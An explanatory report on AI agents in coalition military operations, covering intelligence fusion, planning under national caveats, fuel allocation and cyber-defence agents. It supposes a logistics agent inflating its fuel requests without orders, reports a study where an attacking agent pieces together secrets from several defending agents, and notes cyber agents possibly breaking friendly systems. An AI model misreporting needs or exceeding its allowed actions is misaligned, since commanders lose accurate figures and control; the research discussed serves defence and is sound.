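Tucker's (2026) *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* reports that in September, Amazon's cloud division became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members. Dylan Brown of NCIA, the alliance's technology agency, later explained that policy allows commercial clouds to process material marked NATO Restricted, the level just above unclassified, but not Secret. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* reports his estimate that about 80 per cent of administrative and operational work takes place at the Restricted level.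 Vandier's problem therefore mainly concerns the rest, which probably includes most reports like A's radio intercept.

Some governments also want a "sovereign" cloud, but RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) finds little agreement on what that means. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposes shared cloud infrastructure in which each ally still owns its data. That might make governments more willing to share, but it would not ensure that agents merge the data correctly.

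### Counting one source twice

Suppose the odds that the battery is in the forest are 1 to 4 before the radio call, a probability of 20 per cent. The call is six times as likely if the battery is there as if it isn't, so it raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent.

A has also shared the call with B. B's agent rewords it and sends it to the orchestrator, which now has a report from each country. If the orchestrator treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 4, or 90 per cent. The commander may order a strike because of the extra 30 percentage points, even though the second report added no new information.

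A provenance record prevents this if every report carries an identifier for the original observation. The orchestrator then matches both reports to observation A-117 and applies the factor of six only once. The identifier can be a random number that means nothing outside A, so it need not reveal the source.

More often, reports overlap only in part. Suppose A and B both know of the call, and each also has separate evidence that doubles the odds. Each then reports odds of 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Counting the call twice gives 36 to 1, or 97 per cent. The correct odds are 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, because the call multiplies the odds by six only once, and the two separate pieces of evidence each double them.

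The orchestrator can reach that answer without seeing the separate evidence. It multiplies the two countries' odds and divides by the odds that follow from the shared information alone, which are 1.5 to 1:

3 × 3 ÷ 1.5 = 6

With *n* countries, the correction is to divide by the shared odds *n* − 1 times. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tested this with three agents that each had a private sensor reading and a shared inspection report. The correction recovered the exact probability in all 32 patterns of evidence, using two sizes of the Qwen language model. It requires the private readings to be independent given the true state and the shared evidence, and the orchestrator must know which evidence is shared.

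An agent merging reports from countries A and B sometimes can't detect that they share a source. Both countries may unknowingly pay the same informant and give the informant's story different identifiers, and their governments are unlikely to compare lists of informants. They may also buy the same commercial satellite image, but in that case the seller's image number could serve as a common identifier.

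Covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is designed for such cases. It combines two estimates of, say, a vehicle's position when nobody knows how far their errors overlap. If the estimates are *a* and *b*, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe their uncertainty, the combined uncertainty *P* and estimate *x* are:

*P*⁻¹ = ω*A*⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹

*x* = *P*(ω*A*⁻¹*a* + (1 − ω)*B*⁻¹*b*)

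The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks the value that makes *P* smallest. Because the two weights add up to 1, merging an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing, whereas ordinary merging would halve the variance, a measure of uncertainty.

For example, suppose one radar's estimate of a target's position has a variance of 1 square kilometre from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another radar's estimate has the reverse. Ordinary merging gives a variance of 0.9 in both directions, which is correct only if the two radars' errors are independent. Covariance intersection gives 1.8, which is not too low however the errors are related, provided that neither radar's own variances are too low.

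The equivalent for probabilities is to average the logarithms of the odds. Two relayed reports of 60 per cent then combine to give 60 per cent. But two independent reports of 60 per cent would also give 60, when the right answer is 90, and the commander might ignore a real battery. This method is best kept for reports whose provenance records are missing or can't be compared.

### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

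Suppose country A tells its partners that its tanker aircraft are busy on Thursday night, country B announces that a hospital ship will reach the coast that day, and country C closes a stretch of airspace. Each government is allowed to release its own fact, but anyone who receives all three can guess the time and place of a raid.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured this kind of leak with language-model agents. They gave each defending agent a table that was harmless by itself, such as customer names, purchases or insurance claims. An attacking agent, given a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask them, questioned the defenders one at a time. In one case, the combined answers showed that a named man with no diagnosis was monitoring his own heart. The 119 scenarios also included harmless combinations, which the defenders were supposed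 to allow.

The table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker learned nothing, followed by the percentage of harmless ones in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defending model | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | Joint vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1 / 68.9 | 88.8 / 57.1 | 86.5 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1 / 65.9 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 89.9 / 69.7 |
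| GPT-5 | 70.5 / 63.6 | 94.2 / 61.6 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the joint vote, the defenders pooled their records of earlier questions, and any one of them could block an answer. This protected secrets nearly as well as estimating the questioner's intent and interfered less with legitimate work. Even the best combination of model and defence blocked the sensitive request and answered the harmless one in only 61.8 per cent of matched pairs.

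These models are now old, and the attacker had a ready-made plan, which made its job easier. In other ways, the defenders had an easier task than they would in a coalition. Under both of the stronger defences, the agents had a list of the combinations to protect, but a coalition's list would be a catalogue of its members' secrets. Pooling the questions would also show each country what the others had been asking, which could reveal a plan.

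A gateway that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch such a leak. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, concludes that controls on individual steps address leakage by combination less than they address any other kind of leakage. A gateway could compare each new message with everything its country has already sent to the same partner, but not with what the other countries have sent.

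### Facts that matter only together

Agents can also share too little. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted a test that psychologists use on human groups in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the two alternatives, East Town and West City, are ready to receive people. Each agent also holds one private fact: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, or a fire has blocked that truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

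Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The agents tended to discuss what everyone already knew and agree too soon. Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one with seven.

On 18 of the tasks, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts at the start. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, so it could use the facts once they were shared. Releasability rules forbid coalitions from doing this. A lighter procedure looks more practical. For two rounds, each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent accuracy this way.

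Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Silo-Bench* that the trouble comes at a later stage, because agents often gathered enough information but failed to combine it. They ran 1,620 experiments in which teams of 2 to 100 agents tried to solve computing problems, such as sorting a list split among them. The best of three open models averaged 36.9 per cent. The two findings are compatible, since weighing four facts is much easier than sorting a long list. *Silo-Bench* also required every agent to produce the full answer, whereas in a coalition only the orchestrator has to.

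A better model can't make up for a message that leaves out a necessary fact. Suppose country A knows which of two frequencies a radar in the forest is using, and country B knows which of the two the enemy's new battery uses. If the frequencies are equally likely, each country alone puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent. They learn nothing by exchanging those estimates, but they would know whether there was a match if they exchanged the frequencies. Chu and Shen tested a similar problem, in which one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and forwarding the specifications gave 60 out of 60. The two Qwen models had calculated their own probabilities perfectly, so the errors came from sending probabilities instead of the specifications.

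This is awkward for coalitions, because governments often release a conclusion but withhold the evidence. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) suggests that agents need to recognise their own uncertainty and interpret other agents' uncertainty. That should help when each agent's evidence is informative on its own, but both agents in the radar case already report their uncertainty correctly.

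### Masking sensitive details

Vandier suggests addressing the secrecy problem by having AI prepare data before an ally shares them. According to Boursorama, he said an ally does not always need to share its whole "library". AI could select the useful information, mask some details and send only what is necessary.

With this, an officer who now withholds a ten-page report because of one line could release the other pages within seconds. The original would stay on a national system, and current policy would let the masked version go through a commercial cloud if it qualified as Restricted.

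Masking does less to prevent the other failures. If it removes the source, double counting returns, so the coded identifier has to be kept. It can't stop leakage by combination, which Patil and colleagues note can occur even when each agent's data have been cleaned. It may also delete the one detail that a partner needs, such as the radar frequency. It would help if the partner's agent first asked for what it needed. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent held a table and another needed a single entry from it. With a tight limit on message length, sending the table without knowing which entry was needed led to 74 correct answers out of 100, while asking for the entry led to 100. The gateway would have to check each question too, as it did with the one about the bridge.

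The published accounts of Vandier's remarks don't mention who would check the masking. The recipient can't, because it never sees the original. A coalition inspector would need access to the secrets that the masking protects. That leaves the originating country, which should use something other than the model that did the masking. Brown described software agents that continuously check whether systems follow NATO's rules. These agents could confirm that a message has the right label, but judging whether a sentence reveals a satellite's abilities is much harder.

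Human checks on a sample also have limits. If an officer reads 300 randomly chosen messages and finds no leak, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 100 leaks a day at 10,000 messages a day. A system with that leak rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. An officer should therefore read every message that draws on the most sensitive sources, and a separate team should regularly try to reconstruct secrets from everything the country has sent to one partner.

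The originating country has less reason to look for details that it masked unnecessarily, because its partners are the ones who lack the information. Partners would need a way to ask a human officer for a masked detail, and counting how often the officer agrees to release it would show whether the software hides too much.

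## How planning and logistics agents divide tasks and supplies

Once a coalition has a shared picture of the enemy, its staff must decide which state does each task and whose fuel it uses. In the northern road case, suppose the commander now accepts that a missile battery is probably in the forest and wants the road open by Friday. A planning agent has to turn that aim into tasks for national units, and the states have already ruled out some of those tasks.

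### Caveats as limits on a plan

The agent works backwards from the aim. Lorries can't use the road until engineers have repaired the bridge, and nobody will risk the engineers while the battery is active. Suppose this produces five tasks, and countries A, B and C have suitable forces nearby.

| Task | States allowed to do it | National caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the bridge | A, B, C | None |
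| Guard the road | A, B, C | None |
| Fly in supplies at night | A, B | C bans night flights |
| Search the forest | A, C | B's troops may not leave their province |
| Strike the battery | A | B and C allow force only in self-defence |

Without caveats, any of the three states could do any of the five tasks, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 possible assignments. The caveats reduce this to 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 36. If no state can take more than two tasks, only 12 of the 36 remain. Software is appealing because the number of possible assignments grows quickly as tasks are added. With 20 tasks and three states, there would be about 3.5 billion before caveats.

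Suppose C's agent describes its forces in a natural-language summary that omits the ban on night flights. The supply flight appears open to all three states, so the planning agent has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 54 assignments to choose from. Of these, 18 would send C's pilots up at night against their government's orders. An agent that picked at random would choose one of the 18 a third of the time. An agent that looks for the fastest plan may do worse, because if C's aircraft are the closest, the fastest plans will be among the 18. If the summaries also omitted B's caveat, the agent would have 81 assignments to choose from, and 45 of them would break at least one state's rules.

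A summary can also add a caveat that doesn't exist. If the planning agent wrongly treated A as unable to search the forest, it would consider only 18 of the 36 lawful assignments. This error is harder to notice than a missing caveat, because C can refuse a night flight that the coalition assigns to it, but A would not know it had been left out of the search.

Both errors are avoidable in a case this simple. The table holds 15 yes-or-no answers, one for each state and task, and an ordinary program can check an assignment with five lookups. The program should read the caveats from each state's own records, not from the summary. Using a separate program for the check follows the Coalition Agents Experiment, which enforced rules from outside the agents.

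Real caveats are more complicated. Whether a flight counts as a night flight depends on when it leaves, so a two-hour delay can make a lawful assignment forbidden. Some governments may also want to hide their caveats, since an enemy who knew that only A would strike could concentrate on A's aircraft. Each state's agent could then answer yes or no to one proposed task at a time, but this would protect the caveats only partly, because 15 answers would reveal the whole table.

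Frequent replanning makes this harder. *Beyond Linear Planning* (Liikola and Blomvall, 2025) argues that fixed, step-by-step planning is too slow for modern war. It proposes that groups of agents and officers revise plans continuously and change objectives as the fighting changes. The argument is conceptual, and the paper would let agents adjust tactics in combat only with "sufficient authorization". That condition matters a great deal in a coalition, because a government that approved its troops for one objective may not have approved them for the next. Every revision therefore has to go through the caveat check again.

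### Plans that conflict only when combined

A plan can respect every caveat and still fail because its parts don't fit together. In a hypothetical case from Richard and colleagues, an orchestrator assigns a campaign's supply to one agent, its strikes to another and its intelligence collection to a third. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans assume different timings and positions for the same forces. This is joint inconsistency, in which outputs that are valid separately contradict one another when combined. Nobody can find the fault by testing the agents individually, because it appears only when the orchestrator merges their plans.

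On the northern road, it might look like this:

- The supply plan gets fuel to the brigade in time for it to leave between 10:00 and 14:00.
- The strike plan needs the brigade to leave between 06:00 and 11:00, so that it arrives before the enemy recovers.
- The collection plan has a drone to watch over the brigade if it leaves between 12:00 and 16:00.

The brigade can have fuel and a well-timed strike if it leaves between 10:00 and 11:00, or fuel and a drone if it leaves between 12:00 and 14:00, but no departure time gives it all three. An orchestrator could still write that the brigade will move on Friday after a strike, under drone surveillance, and the commander would see nothing wrong with it.

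Richard and colleagues point out that staff officers used to coordinate such plans by talking to each other, and these conversations were also the usual check on the plans. If an orchestrator takes over the coordination, that check disappears unless someone rebuilds it.

Each agent can return its assumptions in set fields, such as the unit, the place and the earliest and latest times, so that a program can compare the plans two at a time. Comparing pairs is enough to check whether the plans can share a single departure time, because if every pair of time windows overlaps, all of them share at least one moment. For shared equipment, the program must also add up what all the plans need. If the coalition has five tank transporters and three plans need two each, any two plans fit, but all three together need six.

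Such checks can't show whether a plan is sensible. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other takes away the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. Both reassign a single unit and might satisfy every caveat, but the second could be disastrous.

Because agents' outputs vary from run to run, two staffs that give the same planning system the same problem may receive different options. If the staffs belong to different countries, each may start moving fuel for a plan that the other has never seen. A coalition therefore needs one numbered version of the plan, and each supply request should include the number of the version it serves.

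### The DASH experiments

The best public measurements of military planning software come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which held three rounds in Las Vegas in 2025. In each round, companies and Air Force programmers built tools for one step of battle management, and the organisers compared the results with those of people working without the tools.

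| Round | Step tested | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid answers, with errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, summer | Matching a weapon to a target | Ten options in about 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Officially on a par with people, but not all options workable |
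| DASH 3, September | Drafting courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97 per cent viable for the best tool, against 48 per cent for people |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software. The software had to keep its suggestions within limits such as rules of engagement. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the tools also responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone. Because the crews used the software second, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

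Published accounts differ on the quality of the AI tools' solutions in DASH 2. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported accuracy on par with human performance, and said that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloudy weather.

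Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. But at a similar error rate, software that produces 300 options per problem makes many more errors. The Department of War mentions one tool whose recommendations were 70 per cent valid and could have been more than 90 per cent valid with a single adjustment. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. Subtle faults, such as the one involving the infrared sensor, also take expertise and time to find. If an officer needed two minutes to check each option, ten options would take 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to draft three of their own.

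The speed figures evidently measure different things, so none of them is a general estimate of how much faster a headquarters would become. Taking eight seconds instead of 16 minutes is 120 times faster. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference by counting options per second, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster.

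DASH 3 is the round that matters most for coalitions, because British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. The participants had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship that was adrift. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes conditions that were hard on the human participants. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

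That probably explains much of the people's 48 per cent, although the software had to work from the same briefing. The best tool reached 97 per cent with help from its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. A coalition would have to do the same for data from several countries, each with its own formats and terms, and keep doing it as the data changed.

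The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. They didn't fully test weather, the source of Claude's example in the previous round. According to the 505th Command and Control Wing, the Air Force unit that published the official account, staff added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant, called some of the tools' output "about 80% solutions". Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan forces can carry out.

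DASH 3 is even more limited as evidence about dividing work between states. The operators came from three countries but used the same tools and unclassified data. The organisers chose an unclassified setting partly so that allies could take part easily, which removed one of the main obstacles a coalition faces. Neither account mentions national caveats. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can draft options quickly for a mixed crew, but it didn't test whether software can assign tasks to three states with different rules.

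A follow-up in May 2026 went further in linking tools. One tool identified objects, a second matched forces to them and a third drafted courses of action. In each simulation, the three came from different development teams, and an orchestrator built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the software. This is one participant's impression, as Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way.

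The organisers of the latest DASH round also changed the rules of engagement during the simulated battle, much as happens when a government alters a caveat during an operation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no figure for how often the tools broke the new rules, which is the result a coalition would most want to know.

### What logistics agents track

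A logistics agent tracks what units have, what they use and what is on its way to them. If a brigade holds 180 tonnes of fuel and burns 60 a day, it can move for three days. A resupply convoy that takes two days to arrive must therefore leave by the end of the first day. The agent does the same calculation for ammunition, spare parts and medical supplies, and revises it when a bridge closes or a unit uses more than expected. In Richard and colleagues' force-allocation scenario, the agent also queries unit reports and supply databases without being prompted, and adds new units to its calculations as they come under the commander.

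NATO plans its supplies with LOGFAS, a set of programs that predate AI agents. In July 2026, staff preparing for a NATO exercise trained at a headquarters in Thessaloniki to use LOGFAS to calculate consumption and model distribution networks, according to NRDC-GR (2026), the NATO corps that hosted the course. The staff did the planning themselves and used the software for calculations.

The alliance is buying an upgrade called LOGSUITE. NCIA (2026) describes the first part as an interim measure that will improve LOGFAS and adapt the alliance's shared map until a complete new system is ready. NCIA's *Initial Solutions for Enablement Support Services (ESS) Logistics Suite (LOGSUITE)* (2025) listed 9 September 2026 as the planned contract date.

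Some allies already share supply data with the United States. Analysts from the US Army's supply command have worked in Europe since August 2022, and the US Army's *Army predictive logistics underpins success in Europe* describes forecasting tools that include data from partner countries. This shows governments will release some figures to an ally they trust, but giving every member's agent access would mean sharing them much more widely.

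The most relevant trial is of the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which the United States is developing to predict shortages and plan around them. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded two contracts for prototypes in January 2026. Federal News Network (2026) reports that tests run from August 2026 to the following March, and that the US Army's command for Europe and Africa is one of the organisations giving feedback. According to ExecutiveGov, the tool must draft realistic courses of action, detect risks and let planners ask what would happen if conditions changed.

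Gallatin AI (2026) announced in July that it would provide the European command with software that forecasts demand, flags shortages and recommends supply movements. For the alliance's eastern flank, the work covers medical supplies and casualty evacuation. Scale AI will provide a separate tool to check the recommended plans. A check by a second company is a sensible precaution if its tool doesn't rely on the same model or the same faulty data. Gallatin promises to make decisions ten times faster but gives no measurements. It says changes in the flow of allied forces are one reason supply plans collapse, but doesn't say whether allies would provide their own figures.

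Two other American tools, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, simulate courses of action and recommend how to arrange supplies under attack, according to the U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*.

The US Army has also proposed connecting LOGFAS to Maven. A diagram in its *Converging Sustainment Warfighting Systems* shows a common information model from the Multilateral Interoperability Programme that would act as a gateway for the data. A planning agent that used Maven could then work from NATO's supply figures instead of guessing them.

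Common data standards would make such links easier. Logistics directors from NATO countries discussed logistics standards in Brussels on 12 and 13 November 2026. Their discussion will feed into a review of the alliance's Logistics Action Plan, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO weighs civilian infrastructure risks in push to bolster wartime logistics*.

### Why states hide their stocks

An enemy who learns that a brigade holds 180 tonnes of fuel and burns 60 a day can calculate, just as a logistics agent can, that the brigade will run out in three days without resupply. A build-up of fuel at one port may also reveal which road an army plans to use.

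States have reasons to hide these figures from allies as well. A government may not want to admit that it is short of ammunition, or may expect allies to ask for some if it has plenty. Its agent might therefore release only a request, such as "60 tonnes by Thursday", and withhold the stock figure. The coalition then has to divide scarce supplies according to requests it can't check.

### Dividing 100 tonnes of fuel

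Suppose the coalition has 100 tonnes of fuel at the port. A and B each need 60 tonnes and C needs 30, which makes 150 in total. The obvious solution is to give each state two-thirds of what it asked for, so A and B get 40 tonnes each and C gets 20.

Dividing fuel in proportion to requests rewards exaggeration. If A asks for 90 tonnes, the requests add up to 180, and A receives half of the fuel, or 50 tonnes. B's share falls to 33.3 tonnes and C's to 16.7. If A asked for 135 tonnes, it would receive the full 60 it needs.

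A's agent could overstate its needs without anyone in A's army ordering it to. Suppose its goal is to obtain 60 tonnes of fuel, and its memory shows that it received 40 the last time it asked for 60. It could ask for 90 to offset the expected cut. B's agent has the same goal and experience, so it may do the same. A and B then get 42.9 tonnes each, barely more than the 40 they got with honest requests, while C drops to 14.3. The coalition also loses any reliable measure of how much fuel its forces need.

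A common cap removes the reward. Every state receives what it asked for or the cap, whichever is less, and the software sets the cap so that the shares add up to the fuel available. In symbols, if state *i* asks for *r*ᵢ and the cap is λ, its share is

*x*ᵢ = min(*r*ᵢ, λ), with λ chosen so that the shares total 100.

Here the cap is 35. C gets its 30 tonnes, and A and B get 35 each.

| Requests from A, B and C | Proportional shares | Shares under a common cap |
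|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 30 (true needs) | 40, 40, 20 | 35, 35, 30 |
| 90, 60, 30 | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 35, 35, 30 |
| 90, 90, 30 | 42.9, 42.9, 14.3 | 35, 35, 30 |
| 60, 60, 50 | 35.3, 35.3, 29.4 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

A and B have already asked for more than the cap, so asking for even more would not change their shares, and asking for less than 35 would only reduce them. Economists call this method the uniform rule. In 1991 Yves Sprumont proved that it is the only rule that wastes nothing, does not depend on which state made which request, and never lets a state gain from a false request.

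The proof assumes that each state has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share is above or below it. In the last row of the table, C asks for 50 tonnes and receives 33.3, which is 3.3 more than it needs. Under Sprumont's assumption, C doesn't want the extra fuel, because it would have to transport and guard it. An army that likes to keep a reserve might want it. Even then, C could gain only 3.3 tonnes by asking for more than it needs, because it can't get more than 33.3 while A and B each ask for 60.

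The rule also treats each division of fuel as a separate event. If the coalition uses today's requests to decide how much fuel to ship next week, A again has a reason to ask for 90. Basing the next shipment on the fuel each force has actually burned would be safer, but the states would have to release figures they may prefer to hide.

Equal treatment can be unfair when one force is much larger than another. The coalition could set the cap per vehicle instead of per state. States would still gain nothing from a false request if the coalition fixed the vehicle numbers beforehand. They would then have a reason to exaggerate those numbers, but allies can count vehicles more easily than they can judge a need for fuel.

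Urgent need is a more serious problem. Suppose A needs its 60 tonnes to evacuate wounded soldiers, and its vehicles won't reach the hospital with less. B needs 60 to move a reserve brigade, and C needs 30 to repair the bridge. The cap gives A and B 35 tonnes each, so only C can complete its task. A commander who gave 60 tonnes to A, 30 to C and the remaining 10 to B would evacuate the wounded and repair the bridge. The uniform rule can't produce that allocation because it doesn't account for what the fuel is for and is based on the assumption that a little more fuel always helps a little.

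If the orchestrator gave priority to urgent requests, agents would learn to label every request urgent. The commander should therefore rank the tasks in advance, using the coalition's plan rather than the states' descriptions of their needs. The software could then fill the essential requests first and apply the cap to whatever is left. An officer outside A's army would still have to confirm that the evacuation needs 60 tonnes and not 45, so A would have to show that officer how many vehicles it was sending and how far they had to travel.

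## How cyber agents defend networks that several countries own

The 100 tonnes of fuel in the last example are at a port in country D, and D's computers run the pumps. An attack on those computers could stop the armies of countries A, B and C. Those countries' cyber agents can't defend the computers, because a state's agent may act only on networks that its state owns.

### Six steps at the port

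Suppose D's cyber agent is monitoring the port's network overnight.

1. **Notice.** The computer that runs the pumps starts sending data to an address it has never contacted before.
2. **Judge.** The agent finds no maintenance planned for that night and puts the chance of an intrusion at 70 per cent.
3. **Choose a response.** It could keep watching, block that one connection, shut down the pump computer or isolate the gateway that links the port to the coalition.
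4. **Act on D's own network.** It blocks the connection and keeps a copy of the suspicious program.
5. **Warn partners.** It writes a message describing what to look for and how sure it is. D's gateway checks the message first, because a warning can reveal which software D uses and where it is weak.
6. **Ask a partner to act.** The program seems to have come from a server that C owns. D's agent asks C to inspect the server and disconnect it if necessary.

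D's agent can refuse messages from C's server, since they arrive on D's network. It can't log in to the server and delete the program, even if it has identified the right machine, because only C knows what else the server does. The server may be carrying requests for medical supplies, for example. The same limit applies to enemy machines. If the data are going to a computer abroad, D's agent can block the traffic at D's border, but disabling that computer would be an offensive operation and need a separate decision by D's government.

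### The architecture from NATO's research group

A NATO research group began designing agents of this kind in 2016, before large language models were in wide use. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out a common design that developers in different countries could follow, so that their agents would be more likely to work together. The design assumes a vehicle, ship or drone whose computers the enemy has already infected. Jamming may have cut its radio link, and any crew probably has neither the time nor the skill to fight malware, so the agent has to do most of the work alone.

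It has five main functions, which correspond closely to the steps at the port.

| Function | What the agent does | Step at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Collects data about the system and itself, and compares them with known patterns of trouble | Notice, judge |
| Planning and action selection | Drafts possible responses and ranks them by cost, speed and risk | Choose a response |
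| Action execution | Carries out the response, checks its effects and adjusts it | Act |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Exchanges information with other agents, a control centre or a person | Warn, ask |
| Learning | Uses the results to improve the other functions | Afterwards |

In one of the group's examples, infected maintenance equipment passes malware to a parked military vehicle. An agent in the vehicle's management system detects unusual activity and alerts the agents on the other computers. Because of the alerts, the agent protecting the radio blocks unauthorised changes before the malware can take control of the radio. But all these computers belong to one army, so nobody has to ask a foreign owner for help.

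The agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides and within its rules of engagement. It may copy itself to another machine only in exceptional cases, and only within a friendly network whose computers are authorised and cooperative. Because C's server is friendly to D, a coalition would have to specify that only C can authorise D's agent to enter it.

Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may "break" a friendly computer or delete important data. They argue that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction that the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This trade-off is reasonable for a single vehicle, because its crew faces both dangers. In a coalition, however, one state's agent may take a risk that harms another state's troops. The group left joint planning between agents, which would address this problem, to later research.

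### What engineers have built since

An international working group built the first prototype in 2021. According to *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023), it could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action, but only in a narrow set of scenarios, and it did not yet include automated reasoning. It also ran as several software packages at once, which could overload the small computers in drones and weapons. CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2023) judged the field's capabilities "rudimentary" compared with what real networks would require.

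Two other NATO research groups adapted the idea to Protected Core Networking, in which states contribute segments to a shared military network. *Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents for NATO* (2023) describes two kinds of agent. One works inside a single nation's segment and protects the physical links and data routing. The other works in a user network attached to the core and protects the applications there. An agent inside one nation's segment has a clear boundary. The paper presents a design and a plan for experiments, not a system in service.

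Language models have since made the agents much better at judging what they see. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which fixed rules quickly contain familiar threats and language models handle cases that require piecing together evidence over time. This division is necessary because raw logs arrive faster than current models can read them, and because a model with unlimited freedom to act could do serious damage itself. The researchers ran seven sequences of attacks based on real intrusions on two replica networks that included industrial equipment. The system defended successfully against repeated break-ins, several attackers at once and attacks on physical processes.

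### The 2022 experiment

NATO's best-documented trial of such an agent took place at Cyber Coalition 2022, an annual exercise run from Estonia. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Exercise Cyber Coalition 2022 Concludes in Estonia* (2022) reports that more than 1,000 cyber defenders attended, including teams from 26 allies. In the experiment, each of six teams had to set up computer services and a small simulated power grid at an imaginary military base, on a network it had never seen, while attacking the other five teams.

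At NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, the organisers gave three randomly chosen teams a prototype agent from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The agent mapped the network and likely attacks, and advised its users on what to do next. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) bases its assessment on the teams' own reports and the total time their systems stayed up.

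All six teams kept their grids online, so that result doesn't show whether the agent helped. Total uptime is a finer measure, but with only six teams it would have been weak evidence even if the three teams with the agent had taken the top three places. If the agent made no difference, that would still happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. With ten teams, five of them using the agent, the same chance of those five taking the top five places would be one in 252.

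The results are more uncertain because the teams knew whether they had the agent, which may have influenced their reports. The teams were also attacking one another, so the agent could have put a team ahead by improving its attacks rather than its defence.

Three teams are also too few to rule out harm. If a flaw in the agent cut the power in one deployment out of four, there would still be a 42 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) that none of the three teams lost power. A trial of this size is more useful for finding out whether operators can work with the software on an unfamiliar network. Blakely and colleagues found that the agent's automated responses and its interaction with operators could be improved. Because the teams were opponents, the experiment could not test whether one country's agent can warn or help another's.

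### When two correct defences conflict

Suppose the intruder at D's port may also have reached the gateway. D's agent isolates the gateway at noon, and D's engineers need 18 hours to check and reopen it. C's logistics agent uses that gateway to confirm that fuel is ready for the brigade on the northern road. The resupply convoy must leave by midnight to reach the brigade in time, as in the earlier fuel calculation. Without confirmation, C's agent holds the convoy until six the next morning, so the brigade runs out of fuel six hours before the convoy arrives.

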